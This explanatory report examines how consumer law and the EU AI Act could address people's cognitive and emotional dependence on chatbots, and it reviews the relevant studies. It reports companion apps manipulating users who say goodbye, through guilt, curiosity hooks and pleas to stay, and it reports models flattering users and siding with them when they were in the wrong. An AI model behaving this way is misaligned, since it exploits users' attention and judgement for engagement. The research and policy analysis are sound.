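# Regulating cognitive dependence on AI as a consumer protection issue

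## What is dependence on AI, and why might consumer law deal with it?

Dependence on AI loosely describes several ways in which people come to need, or feel they need, an AI system. Most discussion concerns chatbots, programs that produce fluent replies to whatever a user types or says. Companies design or market companion chatbots, such as Replika, for ongoing, relationship-like exchanges. They sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, though some people also use these for company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

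Consumer protection law governs how businesses may treat the people who buy or use their products. Legislators wrote it to address problems such as false advertising, hidden fees and high-pressure selling. Chatbots are consumer products too, and a company's design choices can make users more or less likely to depend on them. Consumer groups, lawyers and legislators have therefore begun to ask how far the same rules apply.

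### Four patterns of use

Cognitive dependence on AI means relying on it for thinking, writing or deciding so much that one does these things worse, or feels unable to do them, without it. An example is a manager who has had a chatbot draft every difficult email for a year and cannot get past the first line of one when the service goes down. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) understood AI dependence similarly, as habitual use and delegation together with a loss of ability.

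Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company in a way that harms the user or displaces human relationships. An example is a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening and no longer answers his sister's calls. Compulsive use continues even though the user wants to stop or is harmed by it. For example, a student might plan to close the app at eleven but still be typing at two most nights. Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or unsuited to the task. For example, a traveller might rely on a chatbot's incorrect answer that he needs no visa and discover the error only at the gate.

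One person can show all of these at once, but each can occur without the rest. Overreliance has the clearest boundary. In research on AI-assisted decisions, Nguyen and colleagues explain, reliance becomes excessive when the output was wrong or harmful and the user accepted it anyway. Emotional support has no such marker, because a threshold based on intensity would require somebody to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. They look instead at the quality of the use, whether it has become compulsive, say, or has crowded out other sources of support. (Their own term for the result is "emotional overreliance", which is close to emotional dependence as defined above.)

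Cognitive dependence can develop even when the machine makes no mistakes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures in the use of AI agents, describes it as a habit that forms over months in which the system performs as expected. A chatbot that was never wrong would cause no overreliance but might cause a great deal of cognitive dependence, since people most readily hand over the work that a machine does well. People can also use a tool every working day and still check what it produces, as many of the 119 software practitioners did in a survey by de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026).

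People can also be attached to an AI without using it compulsively. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites an experiment in which five weeks of social and emotional use raised people's attachment to the AI but not their dependence on it, and adds that heavy use may remain purposeful and controlled. For similar reasons, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, does not count very long conversations or calling the AI a friend as dependency. It also excludes preferring the AI to other resources, as long as those resources remain available and still work.

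These distinctions matter for law because the remedies differ. More accurate answers and a warning to check them would reduce overreliance, but greater accuracy may well deepen cognitive dependence. A reminder to take a break might help with compulsive use, but it does little for someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day and has stopped writing anything himself.

### The basic tools of consumer law

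Consumer law's most familiar tool is the ban on deception. In the United States, its main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the agency's policy (FTC, 1983), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. Leaving out helpful information is not automatically deceptive. With chatbots, the most obvious candidates for deception are claims about what the product is. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (BEUC, 2026), which a legal clinic at Sciences Po wrote with the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that companies may mislead people when they advertise an AI companion as having a mind or a capacity to understand. Character.AI, for example, once promoted its product as "AI that feels alive".

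Bans on unfair conduct go further, since they can apply where nobody has lied. In American law a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC set out this test in 1980, and Congress later wrote it into the statute. One example in the 1980 policy is a dance-studio chain whose teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until he had signed a contract. The conduct was unfair because the salesmen kept the customer from deciding freely, even though he knew what they were selling.

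European law achieves a similar result through different rules. Article 5 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. The directive also bans misleading practices and aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The term covers decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product.

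Both systems judge a practice by its effect on an imaginary consumer. In Europe this is the average consumer, whom the courts describe as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Critics have long objected that few real people are like that. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call a 2024 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on cognitive biases a "cautious update" of the benchmark. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of people who are particularly vulnerable to it through infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen this, authorities judge it from the position of an average member of that group. The FTC does something comparable for practices aimed at children, the elderly or the terminally ill. Loneliness is not on the European list, although the European Commission's guidance treats vulnerability as dependent on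 the situation, and BEUC argues that companion apps target lonely people.

Other rules tell a business in advance what to do. A disclosure duty requires it to give customers information, as when a lender must state the interest rate, but leaves the choice to them. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) describes a recurring question in this field, which is whether lawmakers should go further and ban some bargains outright, even when both sides are willing. A cap on interest rates is one such ban. A design duty concerns the product itself. For example, car makers must build vehicles that pass a crash test, regardless of what they tell buyers. For software, the main targets so far have been dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make, and addictive design, which encourages people to use a service longer or more often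 than they would choose to.

Consumer law works only if someone enforces it. The FTC and state attorneys general in the United States, and national consumer authorities in the EU, can investigate companies, impose or seek penalties, and order changes. Individuals can also sue, alone or in groups, where a statute or the law of negligence gives them a claim. Bereaved families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI on such grounds. A negligence claim rests on a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. The timing of enforcement matters a good deal when harm develops slowly. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) points out that general state laws on unfair and deceptive practices typically react to harm rather than requiring companies to assess or reduce risks beforehand.

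### The case for treating dependence as a consumer problem

The economic argument starts with unequal information. Goutbeek (2026) writes in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, that the company behind a chatbot has extensive data on how people use it, while users, parents and regulators have no equivalent data on how the product behaves towards its users. A developer can test two versions of a farewell message to see which keeps more people online, but a user sees only his own conversations and cannot tell whether he would have logged off sooner with the other version.

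The company may also earn more when people use the product more, most clearly when it sells advertising. Advertising revenue grows with the time users spend and with how intimate their disclosures are, and OpenAI announced advertising for the free version of ChatGPT in January 2026. Subscriptions can also make dependence profitable, because the most profitable subscriber uses the product little but cannot bring himself to cancel. Goutbeek considers subscriptions much safer than advertising, because the provider pays for the computing power each prompt uses and so benefits most from subscribers who get great value from little use. That seems too generous, since the same paper explains how attachment can stop people from cancelling. Customers can easily switch to rival chatbots, so a bond with one particular system helps keep them. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had grown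 attached to it protested, and the company restored it within days.

The benefits of using AI also appear sooner than any harm. Someone who asks for a finished letter gets it in seconds, but any loss of her own ability to write one shows up much later, if she notices it at all. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* describes the harm as a gradual substitution of AI output for a person's own judgement, in which unused capacities fade and damage occurs well before anyone could diagnose it. A free trial or a recommendation from a friend who signed up last month cannot reveal this harm.

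Together, these points weaken the usual reason for leaving a market alone, which is that sellers who depend on repeat business have little to gain from misleading customers. The FTC gave this reason in 1983 when it said it would look closely before bringing a deception case over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge. Chatbots are cheap and constantly used, but their long-term effects are hard for customers to judge. Repeat business, normally a sign of satisfaction, can also be a sign of dependence. This argument about incentives shows only that competition is unlikely to correct dependence on its own. How often dependence occurs and how much of it design causes are empirical questions.

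### Why the fit is awkward

People want these products, often for good reasons. They use AI to understand things, express themselves and cope with distress, and Goutbeek notes evidence that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness in ways that scrolling through social media does not. A dependent user may have what he asked for and want more of it, whereas the typical victim in a consumer case ended up with something he did not want. In its 1980 policy, the FTC said that it brings unfairness cases to remove obstacles to free choice and "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". People disagree about whether the law should protect competent adults from their own preferences, and dependence makes the question harder because the wish to continue may come partly from using the product.

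Many users also pay little or nothing, and consumer law is best suited to financial harm. In most American unfairness cases the substantial injury is financial. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, emotional impact alone is not ordinarily enough, although the FTC left room for extreme cases with tangible injury. European law focuses on economic behaviour. Its definition of a transactional decision is broad enough to include decisions about using a product, but someone who has lost confidence in his own judgement has not obviously made a bad transaction. He has given up time and personal data, which are harder to document as losses than a payment.

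Dependence builds up over thousands of exchanges, nearly all of them unobjectionable, whereas an ordinary consumer case involves a specific event, such as a false claim or a signature under pressure. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a single supportive reply may be appropriate while a long run of replies that reinforce withdrawal from other people may not be. An investigator who reads messages one at a time can therefore miss the problem. It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from the many other causes of depression and isolation, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that a legal test based on diagnosed illness lets companies point to those other causes. It would rather test whether a specific feature operates on an identified path to harm. That is easier to show, but it would require courts and regulators to act on a risk before they can identify an injured person. Loss of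 skill is hard to prove even after it has happened, because hardly anyone has a record of how well they wrote or judged before they started using AI.

### Two test cases

Two invented cases illustrate these difficulties. In the companion case, a man in his fifties who lives alone pays a monthly subscription for an app advertised as a friend who is always there. He has no psychiatric diagnosis, and he knows that he is talking to software. The app stores what he tells it and brings it up weeks later. It sends him unprompted messages saying that it missed him, and when he types that he is going to bed, it replies with pleas to stay. He often stays longer than he meant to. Over a year, he has let most of his friendships lapse, and he has twice opened the cancellation page and closed it again. Little of this is unusual. BEUC lists stored memories, mirroring of the user's mood and unprompted messages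 among the features of companion chatbots, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identifies six manipulative tactics that such apps use when users say goodbye.

In the assistant case, a woman in her thirties uses the free version of a general assistant, at first for awkward work emails, then for nearly everything she writes, and soon for decisions such as which flat to rent, how to answer a colleague, and whether to change jobs. The assistant tends to agree with her and answers confidently. Nobody marketed it to her as a friend. It never pleads with her to stay, it sends no reminders, and she can close it in a second. Most of its answers are good, and she cannot name one that did her serious harm. After two years she still recommends it to her friends, but she writes worse on her own than she used to, and she makes worse decisions alone and trusts them less.

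## What do studies show about dependence and the design features behind it?

Many people have used a chatbot for company, but few do so often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, matched to the census. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general assistants (68%) and seldom used apps designed for companionship (5%). In a survey of 404 regular users of companion apps, described in the MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 15% logged on every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

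Neither survey measures how many people are dependent, and time spent is a poor proxy for that. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults who considered themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others and had increased their use more, but their sessions did not differ significantly in length.

### Attachment over weeks and months

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants then answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic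 use. The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it. The average score after the first week was 1.45.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. The coefficients on daily use were small: 0.03 on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.10 on the dependence scale. The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

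The features that the researchers did assign seem to have mattered less. The March 2025 version of the paper reported slightly lower dependence among voice users than among text users, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. But those figures were adjusted for minutes of use, and the voices had led people to talk longer. Adjusting for something that the treatment changed can produce differences that random assignment alone would not show. The abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, another version of the paper, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, which is the safer conclusion. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so either ChatGPT or the season could have caused the drop.

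Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, altered the chatbot's manner directly. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers to add to or subtract from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Adding it made the model friendlier, so that it joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and confided in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers produced five versions by varying the amount they added or subtracted. The 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while 1,506 other people had a single conversation.

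In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, people with friendly versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end they were about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. There was one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of a cold one. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version against people who discussed politics with a cold one, they found one additional case for every 11 people.

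This pattern alone is not emotional dependence, and the friendly versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health. But people who discussed emotional topics finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly model because the friendliest version put people off. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on a scale where an unaltered Llama is at zero and attachment peaks at 0.5.

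Companion chatbots may also be less habit-forming than critics suppose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Longer studies have to observe people's existing use rather than assign it. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over twelve months, and 979 of them completed all four rounds. PsyPost reported the result under the headline *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable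 Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the users most like the man in the companion case, who had small social networks and habitually sought emotional support from companions, also reported lower well-being.

These findings are equally consistent with companions displacing friends and with people turning to companions as their friendships fail. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tries to separate the two by statistically matching companion users on Reddit with similar people and comparing how each group's posts changed. The companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching can't account for differences missing from the data, which may include a divorce or a lost job.

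### Evidence of relief

AI companions can also make people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues) reports experiments in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people felt less lonely after each session. They also underestimated how much the companion would help. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two more studies in which the relief was comparable to that from human contact. Some of the relief may last, at least for people who start out very lonely. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Chinese study in which severely lonely students who used Replika still showed a benefit after five months.

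The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that chatting with an AI eased students' loneliness no more than keeping a journal. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

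Much of this disagreement arises because researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbot with different alternatives. A man can feel better every evening after talking to his AI companion and be no less lonely at the end of the year. Whether the companion leaves him worse off depends on what he would have done without it, and most lonely people don't have the alternative of a stranger willing to text them every day.

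### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence about a specific design feature concerns how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors, reports on 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and two of them judged the app's reply. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot,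 and 13% used the language of physical restraint.

The paper's abstract describes this as 37% of 1,200 "real farewells". That percentage is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and the figure for all 1,200 conversations is 31%. The researchers sent the farewells themselves, to commercial apps. In three sets of conversations with actual users, only 12% to 23% contained a goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the tactic can reach the most engaged users.

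To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. They stayed for 98 seconds if Jessie said she wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, and for 42 seconds if she pleaded that she existed solely for them and needed them. The average number of further messages rose from 0.23 after the neutral reply to 3.60 after the curiosity hook, a proportional increase that is large partly because the starting number was so close to zero. In a repeat with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

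Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness.

This is strong evidence that the messages delay people who are trying to leave, but much weaker evidence about dependence, because the participants were paid and new to Jessie, and nobody checked whether they wanted to come back the next day. The plea may even drive customers away. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short mock exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plea raised the average rating from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the curiosity hook did not raise it. Someone who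 has confided in a companion for a year may react quite differently to the plea.

### Simulated feeling, memory and availability

Critics worry that simulated feeling encourages users to treat a product as someone with needs, whom it would be unkind to leave. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives good causal evidence that a friendly manner increases attachment. It cannot isolate the effect of simulated emotion, because the steering vector also changed the model's humour, self-disclosure and claims about its own life. The OpenAI and MIT trial provides a counterexample, as it found no increase in dependence with an expressive voice that sounded happier and more empathetic than the neutral one.

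A chatbot with memory can ask after a user's sister by name, which might make it feel more like a friend, and users might hesitate to move to a rival because they would lose the shared history. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without it. But memory mostly made no difference to how engaging they found the model, how attached they became or how they felt after a month. It moved their view of the AI from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14 for the friendly manner. Four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to show its full effect, and the researchers did not test whether it made people reluctant to switch products.

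Constant availability removes the limits that other people impose by being asleep, busy or bored. It could also deepen cognitive dependence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder and they delegate even more to AI. They did not test this explanation directly. The evidence on emotional dependence is mostly a link between heavier use and worse outcomes. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial were more likely to say a final goodbye to the AI than people who had talked to it once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups. A proper test of constant availability would randomly assign some users a chatbot that is unavailable at night.

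Of these design features, unprompted messages have the weakest evidence, although their purpose is the easiest to see. They reopen a conversation the user had ended, so the user doesn't have to decide to come back. The farewell experiments come closest to testing them, but in those experiments the user had just written to the app and was expecting a reply. None of the trials described here compared users who were sent unprompted messages with users who weren't, though a company with a million users could run that comparison in a week.

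SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC studied such features in real products. Over six weeks in December and January, their testers posed as three invented users in unscripted sessions of about half an hour. "Mark", who wanted something like a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who sought advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, used Character.AI, and "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. The testers judged that Replika had strong safeguards but fostered dependency, and that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content. Snapchat switches My AI on automatically and pins it to the top of the user's list of chats, as if it were a friend. Character.AI and My AI both rejected a tester who gave an age that was too young, then accepted the same email address with an older age, whereas Replika blocked the address.

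Each persona used only one app, so the test cannot show whether the apps would have treated the same person differently. It also cannot show whether a product makes anyone dependent, because the testers were pretending to be lonely. The test is most useful as a record of what the companies offered and how their chatbots replied at the time.

### Agreeableness

A chatbot that takes users' side is pleasant to consult and gives them little reason to ask anyone else. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The team also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average,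 the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either an agreeable or a critical model. Those who talked to the agreeable one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute, gave similar results. People's judgements did not differ significantly with whether the tone was warm or neutral, or whether they were told the advice came from a person or an AI. This suggests that laws that rely on reminding users they are talking to a machine may not work well.

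The experiments give good evidence that agreement affects judgement, at least straight after a conversation. The claim about dependence in the paper's title is less secure, because the researchers asked people what they would do but did not observe whether anyone came back. The experiments also lacked a neutral version of the model for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking the critical model.

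### Performance after the AI is taken away

Experiments on cognitive dependence typically let people work with AI, then remove it and compare them with people who never had it. Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans in total. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them and the unaided group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

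That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could meet the second requirement by using the AI's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, whom they screened before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was larger, at 76% against 89%, and the AI group again skipped more.

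How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Participants chose their own approach, though, so the hints may not have caused the better scores. Either missed practice or annoyance at losing a useful tool could explain the results. All three sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the tests came immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts, and one that faded within hours would hardly count as a loss of skill.

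Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and that a tutoring version that guided students partly prevented the harm. Shen and Tamkin's 2026 experiment for Anthropic on learning to code and a 2025 MIT study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues raised similar concerns, but both had small samples.

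Students and novice programmers may fail to acquire a skill, whereas the woman in the assistant case lost one she already had. The closest parallel to her case comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists, the doctors who search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell after they began using it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload over the same period could account for some of the drop.

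Newer experiments have produced mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. People's scores with the AI also overstated what they could do without it, which may be one reason users fail to notice their skills declining. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI help raised scores while people had it but made no reliable difference afterwards. People who did most of their reasoning aloud with the AI later outperformed those who had never used it. Among 97 participants, however, higher scores with the AI tended to go with lower scores alone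 (a correlation of −0.31).

Short experiments make it plausible that handing over emails, the choice of a flat and career decisions to an AI for two years would weaken someone's skills, but no experiment has tested this. The short experiments can't be used to estimate how much the skills would weaken or how quickly they would return with practice.

### What a regulator or court could prove

A regulator would have the strongest case against farewell messages. It could repeat the audit on the current version of an app and record how often the app pleads with people who are leaving. The experiments show that such messages keep people in a conversation they have said they want to end. Under European law, a decision to keep using a product can be a transactional decision. Companies can also offer a companion without these messages, as Flourish does. A company might reply that its product relieves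 loneliness, but the relief comes from the conversations, and no evidence suggests that the pleas add to it. The company behind an app such as Character.AI, where users create many of the characters, might also argue that a user wrote the clingy personality.

It would be much harder to show that the messages injured anyone. Half a minute of unwanted conversation is a small loss, even if it happens every night. To claim more, the man in the companion case would have to show that the app caused his friendships to lapse, and the company could point to evidence that people often turn to companion apps because they are already lonely. The trials would not help him much. Kirk and colleagues found no harm to health, on average, from an AI's friendly manner after four weeks. In their strongest comparison, the odds of wanting the AI more while liking it less rose by 70%, whereas some American courts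 look for at least a doubling of risk before inferring from statistics that an exposure probably caused a particular person's injury. A regulator acting for users in general would not need to prove what happened to him, but it would still need evidence of harm or likely harm where the law requires it.

The woman in the assistant case has less evidence. Her chat history would show what she had delegated, and her old emails might give a rough idea of how well she once wrote, but she has no comparable record of her decisions and no manipulative message to cite. She has a better argument about agreeableness, because Cheng and colleagues show that flattering advice distorts people's judgement of their own conduct, though they do not show that people judge worse once they stop using the AI.

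Companies could fill many of these gaps from their own records. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes how OpenAI and MIT researchers also analysed about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users over three months. Results from a company's own tests of farewells, reminders or levels of warmth would be even more useful. Regulators can demand these results during an investigation, but a private claimant in the United States would usually have to get a lawsuit past its early stages first.

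## Does the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation cover AI that fosters dependence?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harm people by exploiting certain vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They can cover a companion chatbot that makes its users dependent, but only if it has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They are a much poorer fit for a general assistant whose users slowly lose skills.

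The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest official interpretation of the two bans. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wants national authorities to draw on them so that they decide similar cases the same way across the EU.

### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

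A regulator has to establish every element of the ban. A company must have sold, supplied or used an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. In paragraph 61, the European Commission adds that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a separate condition and describes the overall threshold as high.

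Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, as when a video flashes an image too briefly to notice. Purposeful manipulation matters more for chatbots. The European Commission defines it in paragraph 67 as a technique designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, typically by exploiting a bias, a psychological weakness or the person's situation. Paragraph 68 extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an AI companion's plea can be manipulative even if the user recognises it as an attempt to influence them.

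The Commission interprets the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as applying even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate users. Under paragraph 69, it covers a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or that learned to win approval from human raters by manipulating them. Companies have a defence if the behaviour is "merely incidental" and they have taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce harm. Under paragraph 40, makers of general-purpose chatbots should likewise build in safeguards before release, such as safe design, restrictions on use and user controls. A company that had measured how often its chatbot pleads with users not to leave, and had not removed the pleas, would struggle to show that they were incidental.

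Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission borrows here from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so the effect only has to be likely. Authorities usually consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but paragraph 81 allows them to look at a specific individual where the manipulation is highly personalised. That would fit an app that stores what a user tells it and uses it weeks later. Paragraph 79 also sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, since the person should understand how the AI system might affect their own behaviour, and few chatbot users could claim to understand this.

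The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. In paragraphs 127 to 133, the European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate and respectful of people's ability to decide, whereas manipulation is mostly covert and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also matter, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. A company selling an AI companion could argue that its customers have agreed to simulated affection. That is true up to a point, but signing up for friendly evening chats does not mean agreeing to let the app try to stop the user from going to bed.

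### When dependence counts as significant harm

The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Paragraph 88 notes that psychological harm may build up over time and may not be apparent at first. Its example is a companion app that imitates human speech and emotion and uses emotional cues to influence its users. They become emotionally dependent and behave as if addicted, potentially leading to significant harms such as suicidal behaviour. Paragraph 90 similarly describes how addictive design can lead to anxiety and depression, and then to insomnia. Paragraph 82 gives an example of financial harm, in which a chatbot's advertisements exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into seriously harmful purchases.

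Paragraph 134 describes a companion that the ban does not cover. It too has human-like features, responds to emotion and keeps people more engaged, but it does not otherwise manipulate or deceive users in a way reasonably likely to cause "serious psychological, physical or other harms, unhealthy attachment and dependency". Together, the two examples make it fairly clear that warmth and engagement are lawful in themselves.

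The Commission's guidelines are less clear about whether dependence is itself a significant harm or only a cause of one. Paragraph 88 describes significant harms that follow from dependence, while paragraph 134 lists dependence among the harms. A regulator who relied on paragraph 134 could act against an app whose users were dependent but not otherwise harmed. It is safer to treat dependence only as a cause of harm, because the Act explicitly requires significant harm and the Commission advises authorities in paragraph 57 to interpret the bans narrowly, given the size of the fines.

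Under paragraph 92, authorities deciding whether harm is significant should consider its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. These factors suit slow harm quite well. Short-lived effects may count if they occur often, and under paragraph 84 the ban can apply before the harm appears, with addiction-like behaviour as the example. But the Commission also says in paragraph 91 that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. If a company wastes half a minute of a million people's time, the total is more than 8,000 hours, but the company probably has not caused significant harm to any of them.

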